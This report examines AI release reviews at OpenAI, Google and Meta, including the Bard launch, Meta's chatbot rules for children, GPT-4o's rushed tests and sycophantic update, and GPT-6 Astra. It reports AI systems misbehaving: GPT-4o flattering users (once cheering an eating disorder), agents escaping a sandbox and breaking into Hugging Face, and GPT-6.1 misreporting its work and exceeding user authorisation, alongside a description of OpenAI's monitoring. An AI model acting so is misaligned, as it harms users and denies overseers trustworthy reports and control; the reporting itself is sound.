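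The directors kept Altman in his job for almost another year. One reason, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, was that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern (Fortune, 2024). Each could seem plausible on its own, she said, and the directors took years to decide that they could not believe him. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for the records. A director without suspicions would probably have accepted the summary, and the unapproved features could then have reached users while directors believed the safety board had cleared them. OpenAI's current rules let a board committee demand reports, but this also depends on someone knowing when to ask. Directors could catch such discrepancies more easily if they automatically received every decision, including the features it covered, any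 conditions, and the date.

Directors may also hear nothing about a release. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the OpenAI board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

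### The legal department's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI prepared GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and his account differed from Altman's. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then made sure the model went through the board, to be safe.

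On Murati's account, nobody bypassed the review, but a false statement could have led to a bypass if she had relied on it. She had enough access to ask the lawyer directly and the authority to send the model to the board herself, while a more junior employee might have had neither.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the dispute in a 52-page memo to three of his fellow directors. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, shows that he knew little of this at first hand. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported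 or opposed a review.

Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal advice. According to the Business Insider article *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said the advice concerned the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. But the other accounts describe the Indian test as a separate event in 2022, involving an earlier version of GPT-4. The two events may have been merged in McCauley's testimony or in the article.

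Although three witnesses testified under oath, the allegation rests mainly on Murati, who spoke to both Altman and Kwon. Sutskever got his information from her, and McCauley received Sutskever's memo, so a mistake in Murati's account could have passed to both of them. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which could give her a reason to criticise OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she called her criticism of him "completely management related", which makes it less likely that she invented the story to damage him.

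The main uncertainty is still what Kwon advised. He might have told Altman, for example, that no law required a review, and Altman might have taken this to mean that OpenAI did not need one. That would be a serious misunderstanding rather than a lie. Murati described a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts, but she also testified that Altman's statement was untrue.

Altman rejects the general accusation of dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer said Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

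### The directors remove Altman

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them and had made it harder for them to do their job. TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led to the decision. The disputed approvals matter to the directors' complaint because a board needs to trust what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews in order to oversee them. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert, testified that it is "a big problem" if a chief executive withholds such information.

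But the board had other reasons to dismiss Altman. In a memo, Sutskever accused him of undermining executives and setting them against one another, and Sutskever had been considering removing him for at least a year. Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to write, and had at one point supported removing her. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The three episodes fit that finding if their main effect was to make the directors doubt Altman's word.

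The directors relied heavily on second-hand evidence. In his memo, Sutskever suggested several people they might want to interview, but he did not recall discussing such interviews with the other directors. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati had shared her concerns with the directors, but after the dismissal she too pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would collapse.

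Many employees demanded Altman's return. Campbell signed their letter even though she was worried about safety at OpenAI. She feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Altman returned within a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

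## Google's Bard and Meta's chatbot rules

Google's chatbot Bard and Meta's rules for its own chatbots both got through internal review. Shortly before Google launched Bard in March 2023, a manager reportedly edited her reviewers' risk evaluation to remove their advice against the launch. At Meta, legal, public policy and engineering staff approved written rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

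### Google speeds up after ChatGPT

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people quoted in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". Google then became less cautious, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Employees said the leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

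The pressure soon reached Google's product reviewers. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group that checked products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had called AI "the company priority", asked for concerns and said, "Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

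Gennai also prepared her group for compromises. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. In some, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch. Staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products.

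Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers on the project wanted staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of Google Search, testified at the company's antitrust trial that Google did not rush Bard out to beat Microsoft and its Bing chatbot. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* dismissed her claim as an attempt to rewrite history. Her denial could be true in a narrow sense, since a company can order its staff to hurry without planning to beat a specific rival to a specific date. But it doesn't explain away Walker's reported instruction to fast-track AI projects.

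### What the testers and reviewers wrote

Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". When one employee asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. It gave another employee answers about scuba diving that could have caused serious injury or death. In February, someone wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

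These comments are impressions and don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice or whether its rivals did any better. Some people at Google thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the comments should have prompted someone to measure the problem.

In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group completed a formal risk evaluation. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported only that she overruled the evaluation.

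Gennai disputes part of this. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

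In these replies, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation but argued that it did not belong in the document. The disagreement is over whether she made the risks look smaller or larger. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle this, but neither article reproduces them.

The missing recommendation matters even if Gennai did add risks. Every new product comes with a list of risks, so leaders who saw only the list could have assumed that the reviewers found them tolerable. The leaders might have heard about the opposition elsewhere, since thousands of employees had seen the February message, but a complaint in a chat group is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from the people whose job is to assess the product. Google could have let the leaders weigh both opinions by sending them the reviewers' original document with Gennai's corrections attached.

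### Bard and Gemini as experiments

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's launch announcement, called Bard "an early experiment" and warned that it could present false information confidently. In one example, Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Google also limited the number of exchanges in each conversation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that thousands of testers had helped improve Bard's quality, safety and accuracy before launch.

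Google said it limited Bard's release because of the internal debate, so the critics probably had some influence. But according to Gennai, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' right to say whether it should launch. A company may accept more risk when fewer people are exposed, but it still needs to know whether its reviewers think even a small launch is unsafe.

Two years later, Google used a similar label to explain missing safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for all major new models that advanced the state of the art. Google had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

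Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the model had no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google had run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full production launch. But according to TIME, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. "Experimental" was a much better description of Bard's launch, which required users to sign up.

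Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added details of specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). That August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

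Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the model card might have been thin and late because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had finished them and decided to hold back the results. Google says it completed its internal tests, including its assurance evaluations, before the release. If so, Google's decision-makers had the evidence in time, but the delay prevented outsiders from checking it when the model came out.

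In reply to the lawmakers, Google said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. But Google gave the institute access only after the release, so its findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Reuters made Meta's chatbot rules public in August 2025 in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. It defined what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products, including those on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

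The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could tell children that they were attractive, and the document included a sample reply praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also let chatbots argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people, or write false stories about living people if a disclaimer stated that the stories were untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

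According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised document.

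Reviewers are less likely to have missed these passages than a single bad sentence in 200 pages, because there were several related examples and a limit that applied only to children under 13. Somebody had thought about where to set that limit. Whether the approvers failed to read the passages closely or read and accepted them, their approval did not protect children.

A mistake in a standard can also do more damage than a mistake about one release. Suppose a tester finds that a new chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old. If the approved rules allow this, she has to pass the conversation, however careful she is. Testers will have to do the same with later chatbots until someone questions the rules.

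### The pressure at Meta and the court filings

Meta had no single launch date to meet, as Google did in its race with ChatGPT. Current and former employees told Reuters (2025) that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on these claims.

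More evidence emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta over harm to children. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages the state obtained from the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic chats with AI characters who were under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to stop it. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of Meta's companions.

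The same messages give a mixed picture of Zuckerberg's position. According to a February message, he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He apparently agreed with Sinha on the second point. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots open to under-18s. One of them said that safety staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

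Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He also argued that the documents contradicted the headline, because they showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. He is right that the documents show this, but a ban on explicit talk with younger teenagers would still allow romantic chatbots for minors.

None of the messages cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) points out that they show what employees said he had decided, and that a manager might falsely claim the chief executive's support to win an argument. At OpenAI, Mira Murati checked a similar claim about the legal department's advice by asking the lawyer concerned. Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta checked with Zuckerberg.

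US Senator Edward Markey also warned Meta in a 2023 letter about the dangers that chatbots posed to minors. After the rules became public, his office sent another letter, again urging Meta to keep minors away from chatbots.

Meta then changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August a judge added $567 million and ordered measures to protect children in the state, including restrictions on Meta's chatbots. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the company had no deadline for making the changes and planned to appeal. The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, so these sums do not measure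 the harm the chatbots did.

### Whether more reviewers would have helped

The evidence about Meta's rules is stronger than the evidence that Gennai weakened the Bard evaluation. Meta confirmed that its document is authentic, while the claim about Gennai comes from two unnamed people, and she disputes part of it. If the two people are right, Google's reviewers did their job, and the process failed between their review and the leaders' decision. A rule against anyone editing reviewers' recommendations would have fixed that, although leaders under a code red might have launched Bard anyway.

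Such a rule would not have changed Meta's standards, because the departments that reviewed them approved them. Adding another department might not have helped either. Its staff would have read the same 200 pages, worked for the same chief executive and known that he reportedly found the chatbots boring, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

Meta would probably have gained more by giving its child safety specialists a veto over the pages about children. Sinha and Davis had already shown they were willing to disagree by objecting to a related feature. Reuters does not name either among the people who approved the rules, though their teams may have taken part as public policy staff. Outside specialists, who would not depend on Meta for promotion, could also have read those pages.

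The value of a child safety score depends on the rules used to judge the chatbot. Google's insistence on a score of 100% looks much stricter than anything in Meta's document, but a chatbot that flirted with children could have scored 100% under Meta's rules.

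## GPT-4o: the 2024 launch and the 2025 update

OpenAI made two disputed release decisions about GPT-4o within a year. In May 2024 it launched the model, which handles text, sound and images, after giving staff about a week for the final tests of catastrophic risks. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, although some testers at the company had felt something was wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

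### One week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted the year before. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Employees complained, but the testers still had to fit the evaluations into a single week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

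Everyone involved could tell from the party invitation which result the leaders expected, and that made it more awkward to report a different one. The invitation doesn't prove that the leaders would have ignored a bad result, since companies often plan events they may have to cancel.

A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders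 on releases, that it would have little time to study the results.

The fallback plan was a sensible precaution. It made rejecting the newest version much easier, because the company could still launch on the chosen day. However, the plan could help only if the testers found a problem within the week, and the advisers had little time to notice anything the testers had missed.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The representative said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

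The two sides agree on most of the facts but not on whether a week was enough. Even the critics expected GPT-4o to pass, but many employees were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

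### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI released the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category. The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT‑4o's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and as borderline medium for persuasion.

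Most of these results were far from the limit. With ten attempts at each hacking competition task, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of a test in which it had to copy itself and obtain resources without help. Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, enough to raise its persuasion rating from low to medium.

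So the employees who expected a pass were probably right. Rushing a test matters less when the model is far below the danger level, because even a large error would not change the decision. But nobody could be sure how far below that level GPT-4o was until the tests were over.

The card also shows that OpenAI did more than a week of testing. It ran some Preparedness tests during development and a "final sweep" before the launch, which may be the week that the Post described. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions from early March until late June, so some of their work took place after the text version launched on 13 May. METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, assessed the model only after that launch, too late to affect the decision to release it. Apollo thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic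 scheming.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* also noted that OpenAI delayed the voice feature. The delay gave OpenAI more time for safety work on that feature, although the launch date for the text version stayed fixed. In rare cases, testers had seen the model unexpectedly imitate the user's voice. OpenAI built a filter that cut off any voice not on its approved list, and reported that the filter caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests.

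The system card reports that some early testers talked to GPT-4o as though they had formed a bond with it, an observation that matters more in hindsight. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study how the effect developed over longer periods. None of the four Preparedness categories covered emotional dependence, so a month of Preparedness testing instead of a week might have revealed nothing more about it.

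### From months to days

Held's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days for new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The report relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, who said the same work had once taken several months. Testing GPT-4 had taken six months, and one person who tested it said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

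The sources blamed competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models grew more capable.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI also said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Critics had faulted the company for testing intermediate versions, called checkpoints, rather than the final model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were essentially the same as what it released.

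Automation justifies some of the reduction in testing time. A computer can put 10,000 known questions to a model overnight. It helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. If a tester needed two months of exploring GPT-4 to find such a danger, automation would have to make that work about nine times faster for the tester to find it in a week. OpenAI's answer about checkpoints also depends on the later changes being small, and its next public mistake came from changes to a model already in use.

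### How an update learned to flatter

After launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It began rolling out another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT celebrated the hunger.

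The technical name for this fault is sycophancy. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it described the training and, for the first time, its testers' doubts.

To update a model, OpenAI has it write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those with high scores. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

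Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The main reward signal scores the honest answer higher, but users rate the flattering one higher with the feedback buttons.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 | 50 | 82 | 70 |
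| Flattering | 60 | 95 | 67 | 77.5 |

Training pushes the model towards honesty at a weight of 20% and towards flattery at 50%, even though neither answer has changed and no engineer asked for flattery. These percentages are illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, in which staff test a model on stored questions before any user sees it, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those results generally looked good too, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

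OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the update felt slightly off, but they did not call it sycophantic, and several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process either.

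OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI did not say who made the decision or mention a deadline or a rival. The only incentive in its account is that users in the trial liked the product.

The testers could advise against the launch, but they had no recognised way to stop it. Only the safety evaluations could block a release, and these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on sensitive topics such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (the invention of false facts) and deception as well, but mainly used those results to track its general progress.

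The favourable results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn approval from users and then used their approval to check it. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model can do well in both the training and the trial. The expert testers judged the model in a different way, so their doubts were more useful than additional thumbs-up ratings would have been.

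By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This change quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of exposure could affect many people.

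### A rule for problems without a number

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even small changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

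The new rule might well have stopped the April update, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether their objection is serious enough. If the person who wants to launch also decides this, the rule strengthens the testers' case but still doesn't let them block the launch. A stricter rule could delay the launch whenever two expert testers object, until someone has turned their complaint into a test and run it.

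Such a delay would sometimes hold up a good update. In April 2025 it would have done OpenAI very little harm, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o and did not know another was coming. Staff could have spent two weeks asking the model about bad business plans and false beliefs, and counting how often it agreed.

Two weeks would have helped much less if the staff had spent them repeating the existing tests. This is the main difference from May 2024, when OpenAI knew which catastrophic risks it wanted to measure and had people ready to measure them, but gave them little time. A later launch would have addressed that problem directly. In 2025 the company apparently had enough time to complete its checks, but they measured the wrong things and the results were reassuring. The only warning came from people who couldn't quantify their concern, and OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements.

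A company can therefore fix one of these weaknesses without fixing the other. If OpenAI had allowed six months for the Preparedness tests in 2024, it would have learned more about hacking and biological threats, but it would still have had no release test for flattery a year later.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of people who died after using ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, and many of them blame the 2024 launch. The first of these cases to draw wide attention concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself. His family alleges that Sam Altman moved up GPT-4o's deadline to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports that, according to the parents, OpenAI had planned the release for late 2024,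 but Altman chose 13 May after learning that Google would present a new version of its Gemini chatbot on 14 May. He also allegedly overruled safety staff himself when they asked for more time for red-teaming.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November 2025 court filing in which the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

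Later plaintiffs repeat the claim about testing. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for the family of a 24-year-old woman allege that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week". They support this with the anonymous remark about the launch party that the Post published two years earlier, so repeating the claim adds no independent evidence about the testing.

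The Post's report confirms the week of Preparedness tests, the complaints from employees and a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. It does not show that Altman personally overruled anyone, and the Preparedness representative said his team had the full support of top executives. The claim that all the testing took a week also conflicts with OpenAI's statement that red-teaming began in March. Internal messages could settle who asked for more time and what Altman answered, if the plaintiffs obtain them and a court makes them public.

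Even if the plaintiffs prove that the testing was rushed, they still have to connect it to a death. The week of testing that the Post described covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and more of the same tests would probably not have shown how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager over several months. More red-teaming might have, since the outside testers' subjects included self-harm and users' tendency to see human qualities in a model. The Raine family also argues that the tests were the wrong kind, because the danger lies in long conversations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, that OpenAI tested safety almost entirely with single questions. OpenAI does describe red-teaming with longer conversations in the GPT-4o card, but that card is mainly about the voice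 feature.

The plaintiffs in these suits allege that GPT-4o was dangerously flattering from its launch. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update does not address their claims, because it returned users to an earlier version of the same model.

The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a Superior Court of California judge granted a request to coordinate twelve of them, including the Raines', as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In April a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide go ahead, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to a case in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

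Plaintiffs were still filing suits in October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the coordinated cases. In the same week, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of moving from one release to the next with too little testing. The February and April rulings settled only where and how the cases would proceed, not whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly or whether the model had contributed to a death.

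## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one release and one cancellation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although it had rated the model's hacking ability Critical, the most dangerous level in its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September it cancelled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model was less honest about its own work and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI made both decisions itself, after pausing parts of its research more than once that summer.

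### The pauses of July and August

In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) places the break-in among a string of cyber incidents reported by every major AI lab. According to 鲍's *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report, hundreds of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part, but Astra was not among them.

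The break-in happened during internal testing, so a release review could not have prevented it. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time, which its own test models lacked, would have stopped it.

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

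On the night of 6 August, after new tests and expert assessments, OpenAI separately concluded it could no longer rule out that Astra, which was still in development, was Critical. A Critical model can break into well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter isolation, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

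OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of the new security standard and let the rest continue. It had promised in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. The company could argue that it kept this promise, since it announced new controls within a day and had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But OpenAI wrote the controls, judged which work met them, and had a strong interest in resuming the work.

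On 18 August, many Astra projects and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. OpenAI reported that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to combine the safeguards for training and release, and to suit more capable models. Two weeks later, it made its decision on Astra without waiting for the new version, judging the model by the old definition of Critical.

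The monitoring also took substantial resources. OpenAI had previously focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced training runs. It now monitored all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools. For Astra, it monitored all other tool use as well. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

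OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If agents use 1,000 hours of computing time, monitoring them takes roughly another 200. This is much less than 20% of all the company's computing, and the share varies widely from task to task. A rival that skipped the monitoring could spend those 200 hours on research. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both companies were slowing some releases but were still releasing models.

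OpenAI restarted the large training run for later versions of Astra on 28 August. The version OpenAI was about to release had already gone through its own tests.

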